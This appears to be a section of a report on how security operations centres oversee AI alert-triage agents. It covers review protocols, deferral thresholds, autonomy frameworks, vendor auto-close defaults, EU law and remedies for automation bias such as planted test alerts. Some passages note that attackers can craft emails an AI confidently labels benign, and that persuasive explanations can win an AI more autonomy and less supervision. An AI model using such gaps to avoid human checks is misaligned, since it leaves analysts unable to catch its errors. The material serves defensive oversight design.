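Reviewing only flagged mail catches fewer attacks than letting the AI decide alone. The analysts dismissed about ten real attacks that the AI had caught and about nine false alarms, so their review did more harm than good if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Someone still has to respond to the real attacks, and an automatic response to a false alarm may cause more disruption than escalating it would. But a SOC shouldn't assume that having a person check the AI's alarms will always improve the results.

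### What reviewing benign verdicts adds

Having analysts review the mail that the agent labels benign is worth the time if an attack can do any serious damage. It raises recall from 70% to 81% and takes about 11 hours, or roughly one hour per extra attack caught. Bono instead recommends the "resolve-benign" protocol, in which analysts review only flagged mail, arguing that they mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts and so showing them that mail has little benefit. In the trial, analysts did agree more often than the control group, but they still caught over half of the attacks labeled benign.

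The false alarms that review adds are a better argument for the protocol. Reviewing the alerts the AI marked benign catches 11 more attacks but adds about 53 false alarms. The trial's scoring treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so the 11 attacks offset only 43 false alarms, and closing the alerts unread scores slightly better even without counting analysts' time. If a miss is more than about five times as bad, review scores better on errors, and the time it takes is the only remaining objection.

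The protocol improved Bono's main measure, attacks caught per analyst minute, 3.1-fold over unaided analysts in the scenario used here, and 6.5-fold when the agent made no mistakes and 12% of emails were malicious. But analysts spend no time on attacks they never open, so this measure can improve while the number of missed attacks grows.

The paper also concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs", because recall under the protocol did not differ significantly from the control group's. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a four-percentage-point drop in recall (p = 0.497). That p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. The data are too sparse to show whether recall would stay within three points of manual review, which was one of the trial's research questions.

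The other figures are uncertain too. The difference between 81 and 82 is noise, and elsewhere the paper reports the control group's recall as 79%. The 54% catch rate comes from only 56 judgements, so analysts might catch from 8 to 13 of the 20 attacks labeled benign, and probably fewer if the AI's misses were real rather than planted.

### Higher AI recall and rarer attacks

The better the AI is at catching attacks, the less analysts gain by reviewing the mail it marks benign. With the same analyst error rates, reviewing only flagged mail catches 79 of 100 attacks if the AI's recall is 90%, and 87 if it is 99%. This approach catches as many attacks as unaided analysts do when the AI's recall is about 93%. Reviewing all mail would catch about five more attacks per 100 at 90% recall, but on average only half an attack more at 99%.

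Lower prevalence raises the price of each extra attack, because analysts have to read more harmless mail to find it. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations, so a prevalence of 10% or less is more typical than the trial's 20%. The table gives the cost of each extra attack that analysts catch by reviewing benign verdicts, if the AI still wrongly flags 5% of harmless mail:

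| AI recall | 20% of emails are attacks | 10% are attacks | 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 hour, 5 false alarms | 2 hours, 11 false alarms | 25 hours, 122 false alarms |
| 90% | 2 hours, 10 false alarms | 5 hours, 22 false alarms | 49 hours, 244 false alarms |
| 99% | 20 hours, 99 false alarms | 45 hours, 222 false alarms | 494 hours, 2,438 false alarms |

So Bono's recommendation is probably wrong for the top left of the table and correct for the bottom right, unless a missed attack would be catastrophic. A SOC needs to know the AI's recall to tell which part of the table applies to it, and it can't learn the recall from the alerts that analysts happen to correct.

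These figures hold only if analysts keep catching 54% of missed attacks and wrongly flagging 14% of harmless mail. Analysts would probably become more reluctant to flag mail as attacks became rarer, which would reduce both rates. There would then be fewer false alarms than the table shows, but each extra attack would take even longer to find.

### Letting the system choose cases for people

Most of the 400 emails labeled benign are easy to judge, so a system that could identify the doubtful ones would save most of the reviewing time. In selective prediction, a model gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the example, the AI closes 300 of the 400 emails, so its coverage of that group is 75%. Four of the 300 are attacks, so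 its selective risk is 1.3%, compared with an error rate of 5% across all 400.

The right threshold depends on what a review costs and achieves. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, r the share of such attacks that the reviewer would catch, f the share of harmless alerts that the reviewer would wrongly escalate, and c the cost of a review. Write C_FN and C_FP for the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Sending the alert to a person is worthwhile when

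p × r × C_FN > c + (1 − p) × f × C_FP

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a review is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. With the trial's rates (r = 54%, f = 14%), the AI should close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below about 0.44%, so it must be at least 99.6% sure that the alert is benign. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it must be about 99.96% sure. Canale's simulation used far more permissive thresholds of 70% and 90%.

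A system that learns to defer also estimates how well the person would do. It learns from past cases that record the evidence, the person's decision and the right answer. It hands over a case when the expected loss from the person's errors, plus the cost of their time, is lower than the expected loss from its own errors. For example, the AI may be equally unsure about a strange login and a heavily disguised script. The analyst can phone the employee about the login but may be no better than the AI at reading the script, so only the login should go to that analyst.

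SOCs have little of the data this requires, because their records often don't show whether an alert was a real attack and seldom show how analysts perform without the AI's verdicts. Deferral also changes the analysts' work. If they receive only doubtful alerts, those alerts will be harder than the ones the system used to estimate their skill and will include a different share of real attacks.

Both methods can fail on a new kind of attack. A model's confidence mostly reflects how closely a case resembles its training data, so it can confidently label an attack benign if it looks like ordinary activity, and the system then won't refer the alert to an analyst. With a closing threshold of 5%, the ModernBERT detector that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested would have closed between 37% and 60% of the attacks from one unfamiliar family.

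If 16 of the 20 missed emails were confident misses like these, reviewing the least certain quarter would catch only about two attacks, while reviewing a random quarter would catch about three. The certainty threshold is much better than random sampling against familiar attacks but slightly worse against new ones, so a SOC that uses a threshold should also review some closed alerts at random. Relying only on confidence is riskier still because an attacker with access to the same product can adjust an email until the AI classifies it as benign with high confidence.

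### Grading autonomy by task and risk

A SOC can also decide in advance which kinds of work the AI may do alone. The most detailed scheme is by Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. They adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Handle every alert and response by hand |
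| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares a response, such as isolating a server | Approve critical actions |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails | Supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | Runs most operations, including recovery | Set policy and audit |

They calculate the appropriate autonomy, A, from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust T, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

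A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on complexity and risk. Blocking a known malicious address gets an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0, classifying phishing with human review gets 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating a previously unknown vulnerability gets 0.1 to 0.3.

A serious problem with the formula is that enough trust cancels any amount of risk. For a task with complexity 0.8, the maximum risk of 1, and both weights set to 0.5, autonomy is 0.55 (Level 2) when trust is 0.5 and 0.91 (Level 4) when trust is 0.9. Trust depends partly on how well the AI explains itself, so more persuasive explanations would increase its autonomy even if its accuracy stayed the same. Analysts who trust the AI too much would supervise it less.

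The evidence for the scheme comes from attack-and-defence exercises on a simulated port, where attackers tampered with depth sensors, a conveyor belt and an autonomous train. An assistant called CyberAlly, based on OpenAI's GPT models, sorted alerts and recommended responses. Analysts first checked everything it produced and later let it handle some low-risk tasks under supervision. Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

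These are large improvements, but the researchers report no control group, and the defenders may also have improved with practice. The researchers describe misclassifications as rare but don't count missed attacks, so false positives could have fallen partly because of a stricter criterion for flagging attacks. The exercises show that a team can work this way, but they don't test whether the formula assigns the right level to each task.

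This scheme should probably give more weight to how quickly someone would notice a mistake. When CyberAlly blocked something by mistake, analysts could see the block and reverse it. But nobody complains when an alert is wrongly closed, so the error can stay hidden for much longer than a mistaken server isolation, even though closing an alert may seem like a minor administrative step by comparison. A SOC could reasonably let the AI close alerts about reported newsletters while sending every alert about its central login servers to a person, however confident the AI is.

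### What products close by default in 2026

Among the major products whose documentation covers auto-closing, Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent goes furthest. Once an administrator sets up the agent and chooses the alert types, auto-closing is on for all of those types. Microsoft's documentation describes no confidence threshold for closing an alert and no routine review of a sample of closed alerts. The performance metrics it lists are daily activity, average time to triage and computing capacity used, none of which would reveal a missed attack.

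Even without the agent, Microsoft Defender has built-in rules that suppress alerts about common harmless activity. According to Microsoft, a suppressed alert becomes active again if a separate automated investigation finds something suspicious. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on another automated judgement.

Other vendors let customers decide which alerts to close. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* says that its Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. Its triage feature gives a verdict, a confidence score and a recommendation, and each team decides which detections to close, escalate or pass on.

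Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes automatic investigation, which is on by default for customers who have opted in to the agent, but not automatic closing. Customers can add automatic closing themselves. An example in Google's *Agentic Automation* closes high-confidence false positives and sends those with low or medium confidence to an analyst. When Google released the agent for public testing, it defined a "false positive" as an alert without substantial evidence to justify further review. An attack that left few traces in the logs could fit that definition.

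Splunk's documented design is the most cautious. According to its guide, the triage agent "never changes any fields", so the analyst always makes the final decision. But the guide also suggests using the agent's analysis to quickly close findings it rates as harmless with high confidence. Following that advice without looking at the evidence has the same effect as letting the agent close those findings automatically.

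Mitchell (2026), in *SentinelOne opens Purple AI investigation to all customers*, describes an opt-in SentinelOne trial in which the system investigates and responds to threats above a set threshold without waiting for an analyst.

Customers get little information to help them choose among these settings. TechInformed points out that Google's announcement about its agents gave no false positive rates and no detailed criteria for when containing a threat requires human approval.

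### Human review and review in name only

Practitioners mostly want a person to make the important decisions. Most of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed valued language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detection and incident analysis, saying the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the particular organisation. Many of these objections concern facts a person can supply, such as who owns a scanner. They are a reason to send people the alerts where such facts matter, but a weaker reason to have people approve every verdict. The practitioners also said competitive pressure left them little choice about adopting the technology.

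Requiring people to review every alert can easily lead to rubber-stamping. An analyst who approves every benign verdict without reading the alert catches no more attacks than auto-closing would. This can be worse than auto-closing if managers believe a person has checked each alert and therefore don't pay for audits or other safeguards. The analyst's signature may also make the AI's mistakes look like the analyst's.

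That argument applies only if the review is nominal. It wasn't in Microsoft's trial, but in a real queue, with fewer attacks and no prize for accuracy, analysts might catch almost none of the attacks the AI labels benign. A SOC can check this by measuring how many known attacks its analysts catch among the AI's benign verdicts. If they catch almost none, dropping the review loses almost nothing and frees their time for more useful work.

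One option is to have analysts review fewer alerts without seeing the AI's verdict. In the 11 hours it takes to review all 400 emails the AI marked benign with verdicts shown, analysts working at the control group's speed could review about 280 without them. At that group's recall, they would catch about 12 of the missed attacks instead of 11, but raise about 93 false alarms instead of 53. The gain of one attack is too small to count on, but the comparison shows that reviewing every alert isn't necessarily the best use of the hours. It probably overstates somewhat how well unaided review would work, because analysts who knew the AI had already passed these emails would expect few attacks.

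### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

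Awareness is a modest requirement, since a warning in the manual might satisfy it even if analysts kept accepting wrong verdicts at the same rate. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a SOC, the employer controls much of that context, including queue length and the time allowed for each alert.

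Most alert triage tools probably fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre, an example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. But components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify, according to a passage of the Act reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude them, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

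That exclusion doesn't cover every security tool. An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the draft guidelines mention cybersecurity AI as potentially falling into this category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since narrowed the definition of a safety function to cover only systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A triage agent for office email seems unlikely to meet that test, but one built into industrial equipment might. Tools that monitor employees for insider threats might also be high-risk under the Act's separate employment category.

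According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the high-risk duties for categories such as critical infrastructure and employment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Organisations that use AI, including SOCs, must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk category of their tools. This is softer than the original wording, which required them to ensure it. Training analysts about automation bias would be an obvious way to comply, but each SOC still decides which alerts its AI may close.

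## Interfaces, tests and routines that keep analysts checking

After a SOC decides which alerts analysts will review, it still has to get them to check the AI's verdicts. It can change when they see a verdict, what appears beside it, how often they see a wrong one and how much time they have. Most of these remedies come from medicine, aviation and laboratory studies, and researchers have tested few of them on security analysts.

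### Judging before the verdict appears

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer alone first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

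| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people follow wrong AI advice less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that their accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

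That trade looks much worse when wrong advice is rare. In the earlier queue, the AI called 9,415 alerts benign, and ten of them were attacks. If the same changes carried over, analysts would catch one or two more of those attacks but escalate about 470 more harmless alerts. Nobody knows whether the changes would carry over, but experiments in which the AI is wrong a quarter of the time probably overstate how useful cognitive forcing would be in a SOC.

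Delaying the AI's recommendation has other drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison* reports that the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. Singh and colleagues add that a delay can lead to under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust AI. An analyst who investigates properly before seeing the verdict also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

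A delay alone may achieve little. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that making people wait before responding did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in visual search. A delay helps only if people use it to form their own view, and a busy analyst might open another alert instead.

No published experiment seems to have tested cognitive forcing on working analysts. The nearest evidence is the Microsoft trial, in which analysts who saw no verdicts caught more of the attacks labeled benign but also raised more false alarms.

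### Counter-explanations when trust is high

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI might be wrong. For the night-time transfer that the AI explained as a backup, one reason might be that a thief could rent storage from the same provider.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether such reasons work better if people see them only when their trust in the AI is high. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 people in the science task and 20 doctors in the diagnosis task.

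Trust predicted whether doctors switched to the AI's diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if their trust was lower.

One group saw a counter-explanation whenever their last trust rating was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and the accuracy of final answers rose by 8% to 20%. Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them on every problem. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw them. A forced ten-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

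The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. When trust was high, over-reliance was 56% without intervention and 42% with counter-explanations.

A SOC would find this hard to copy, because the method depends on knowing how much the analyst trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from previous answers, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. Their participants also learned the right answer every time, so trust fell after mistakes. If an analyst rarely finds out about missed attacks, their trust might stay above 8 for months. They would then see a counter-explanation on nearly every alert, which is the version that worked less well.

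High trust in the AI can also be justified. The AI in these experiments was right only about 70% of the time, but in the earlier queue, a counter-explanation beside each benign verdict would give reasons against a correct verdict 939 times out of 940. It would make more sense to show counter-explanations only for alerts where a miss would do serious harm, and to cite in each one a record that the analyst can open.

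### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to have the AI gather the evidence and leave the conclusion to the analyst. In what Singh and colleagues call evaluative AI, a tool presents evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one, so analysts have no verdict to copy.

The ContextBuddy experiment displayed evidence without a verdict in every condition, so it can't show whether withholding the verdict helped. Evidence alone can also imply a verdict. If nine bars on a chart point to "harmless" and one points to "attack", most people will take "harmless" as the answer.

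*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a less strict approach, in which the tool drafts a verdict but sets out the evidence in the format analysts use for their own reports. A later version adds screenshots of each lookup. Over four months in a working university SOC, analysts reused the tool's output in more than 90% of their closing reports, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The researchers conclude that easily verified evidence matters most for adoption.

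These results come from real security work, but analysts could reach a 90% reuse rate with or without checking the evidence. Analysts could also add their own investigation routines to the tool's instructions, and those who did so more became more comfortable trusting its output. Adding these routines may make the tool better suited to the job, but the tool might then also skip any log that the analyst never checks.

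### Planted test alerts

Airport screeners almost never see real threats, so airports use a system called threat image projection to test them. It inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, then shows the screener a message saying it was a test. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass an exam before they can resume screening.

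The equivalent in a SOC is a planted alert that reports a simulated attack and arrives in the ordinary queue. To test whether analysts check the AI, the alert also needs an incorrect AI verdict of benign, with a plausible rationale like those Bono made for the Microsoft trial. If the AI correctly labels the planted attack as malicious, the alert tests only whether analysts respond to alarms.

Planted attacks make attacks less rare and give analysts feedback they otherwise lack. Becker and colleagues separated these two effects in experiments where students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment with 81 students, they added 50 screens with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones, which raised the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. On the ordinary screens, detection of the letter they planted more often rose from 71% to 79%, and false alarms stayed below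 2%. Planting also worked without feedback, so the higher prevalence probably explains most of the benefit. Detection of the letter they planted less often improved only among students who got feedback.

In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and people did not get better at detecting the other letter. A SOC that plants only malware alerts therefore shouldn't expect its analysts to get better at spotting stolen passwords. Planted attacks may not have to match real ones exactly, though. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with guns and knives in which planting helped even though the planted weapons differed from the ones people later had to find.

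Tests also lose value if people recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from an airport's system. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat appeared to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or because no terrorist would put it there. This share was 8% for threats in bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats, but they would probably find a smaller share of real ones. In a SOC, analysts might recognise a test by the account's name or by a laptop with no activity before the attack.

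Planting too many tests wastes time. At the rate used in the letter experiment, one planted item for every three ordinary ones, a team would do a third more work. Analysts might also start to assume that anything alarming is a test. To guard against this, the SOC should reveal a test only after the analyst has decided, and treat every escalation as real until then.

Some evidence suggests the method works outside the laboratory. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with threat image projection than at those without it, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Performance data from the system are classified.

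In security, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) showed in *SAIBERSOC* that planting test attacks is technically feasible. Their tool assembles recorded attack traffic, changes the addresses to fit the network and injects it without analysts knowing the attack's type, time or target. They tested it on 124 students, mostly working in pairs, who spent 50 minutes looking for two planted attacks in recorded university traffic. With one configuration of the detection tools, 71% of groups found at least one attack, compared with 57% with another.

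Rosso and colleagues compared configurations, so their experiment can't show whether planted attacks keep people alert. The students knew at least one attack was coming, and false reports carried no penalty. Target's *Synthetics* describes how the retailer feeds artificial events into its logs to check that its rules still raise alerts, which tests the tools rather than the analysts. No published trial seems to have tested whether planted alerts help working analysts detect real attacks.

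Planted alerts are already useful for measuring whole teams, but less so for individual analysts. Suppose an analyst catches 54% of planted attacks in the long run and gets 20 of them a month. The analyst's monthly score would fall below half about 28% of the time by chance alone, so a strict retraining rule like the airports' would often penalize analysts for bad luck.

### Second reviewers and second models

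Suppose two analysts each miss 46% of the attacks that the AI calls benign, as in the Microsoft trial. If their errors were unrelated, and the SOC escalated an alert whenever either was suspicious, together they would miss 21%. They would also escalate 26% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% for one analyst, and take twice as long.

Becker and colleagues report that a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect in some visual search studies but not in others. Two people who read the same persuasive rationale are likely to make the same mistake, so a second analyst in a SOC should see neither the AI's verdict nor the first analyst's decision.

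A second model acting as a critic can find missed attacks with far less analyst time. Suppose a critic as accurate as the first AI examines the 9,415 alerts that the first AI labeled benign. If their errors are unrelated, the critic will flag nine of the ten missed attacks, along with about 470 harmless alerts. Analysts would need about 104 hours to review these at 13 minutes each, or less than 12 hours per attack found. If both models tend to miss the same attacks and the critic flags only three, the review would take almost as long, or about 34 hours per attack found.

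A model used to critique another model's verdicts can easily repeat its errors, because both may have similar training data, read the same incomplete logs or be misled by the same false explanation planted by an attacker. A critic that reads the first model's rationale is even less independent. A SOC should give the critic the raw records, preferably including some that the first model didn't use, and measure its recall on attacks the first model missed. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a critic's objections help working analysts reject wrong verdicts.

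### Breaks, practice and training

The main evidence for shorter review periods is the experiment in which people watching a fast-moving display missed more attacks after half an hour. Alerts stay in the queue while an analyst takes a break, so a strict 30-minute limit seems hard to justify. Rotating analysts between the AI's benign verdicts, its malicious ones and other work would at least keep anyone from spending weeks on only harmless alerts. Rotation is a reasonable guess based on the low-prevalence effect, but nobody appears to have tested it in a SOC.

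Regular practice without the AI may preserve analysts' skill, though the colonoscopy study suggests only that skill can decline, not that practice prevents it. It also lets a SOC measure how well its team performs unaided, which it needs to know to judge whether the AI is improving analysts' decisions.

Tilbury and Flowerday list four factors for adopting automation without automation bias, including training on automated systems, appraising the automation's performance, and choosing suitable tasks and processes to automate. They don't report testing the training. The best evidence on training comes from industrial control. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced an aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although this did not eliminate complacency.

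Security training could use the same approach by showing trainees real attacks that the AI labeled benign, along with its rationales. Trainees should also see how often the AI is right. Otherwise, early errors may make them distrust its correct verdicts, as seems to have happened in Malamas and Koutras's simulation.

### Time allowed and performance targets

These routines work only if analysts have time for them. TechSpective (2017) reported that SOCs usually expected analysts to triage an alert in three minutes or less. That figure is old and comes from a trade article, but a check seems to take much longer. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts in a user study took 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, which is consistent with the 13 minutes per ticket at the university SOC.

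An analyst can close 160 alerts in an eight-hour shift at three minutes each, but only about 37 at 13 minutes. If a manager demands 60 per shift and a full check of each, analysts can reach 60 only by skipping or shortening some checks. They will probably do this on alerts the AI has labeled benign, where it is least visible.

There is little direct evidence of how much time pressure lowers accuracy. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that second-tier analysts under time pressure typically catch 85% to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false positives. But it attributes these figures only to "SOC operational data" and gives none for analysts with enough time.

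Targets should therefore cover more than speed. A SOC could track the share of planted attacks that its analysts catch and the share of harmless alerts they escalate. Without the second figure, an analyst could get a perfect score by escalating everything.

### A worked shift for the 10,000-alert queue

Suppose a SOC builds one review queue from all 585 alerts that the AI called malicious, 300 that it called benign, and 44 planted attacks. Of the 585, 90 are real attacks. The 300 come mostly from important machines or unusual logins. Analysts record their own judgement of each alert, then see the AI's verdict and make a final decision. Because the queue is mixed, they can't infer the AI's verdict from where an alert appears. About 15% of the alerts in the queue are real or planted attacks.

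A second analyst, who has not seen any earlier decision, then checks the alerts that the AI called malicious but the first analyst closed. At the Microsoft trial's rates, there would be about 239 such alerts, including 11 real attacks.

| Work | Alerts | Minutes each | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI called it malicious | 585 | 15 | 146 | Judging first comes from studies of the public |
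| Sample of benign verdicts | 300 | 15 | 75 | Security trial for hiding the verdict, statistics for sampling |
| Planted attacks | 44 | 15 | 11 | Baggage screening and letter searches |
| Second review | about 239 | 13 | 52 | Error rates from a security trial, routine untested |
| **Total** | | | **284** | |

The 13 minutes come from the university SOC's eight tickets, and the extra two minutes, for comparing one's own judgement with the AI's, are a guess. The work fills 44 eight-hour shifts. In each shift, an analyst spends about six and a half hours on roughly 13 alerts that the AI labelled malicious, seven that it labelled benign, one planted attack and five second reviews. That leaves about an hour and a half for breaks, handovers and feedback on the planted attack.

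The second review is probably the best use of time. If second reviewers did as well as the trial's unaided analysts, and their errors were unrelated to the first analysts', they would catch about nine of the 11 attacks. They would also escalate about 110 more harmless alerts. The sample of benign verdicts would contain only about one of the ten attacks that the AI missed. Its main purpose is to estimate how many such attacks there are.

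A SOC that receives 100 alerts a day, roughly the median in Kohgadai's survey, would take 100 days to receive 10,000 and would spend less than three hours a day on the routine. A SOC that receives 10,000 in one day would need 44 analysts. At the speeds Banstola and colleagues measured, an AI that gathered the evidence but withheld its verdict could bring the total for 10,000 alerts below 200 hours, but the analysts' first judgements would depend on evidence the AI had selected. At three minutes an alert, the calculated total for the same routine falls to 58 hours, but analysts would have to skip most of the lookups to work that fast.
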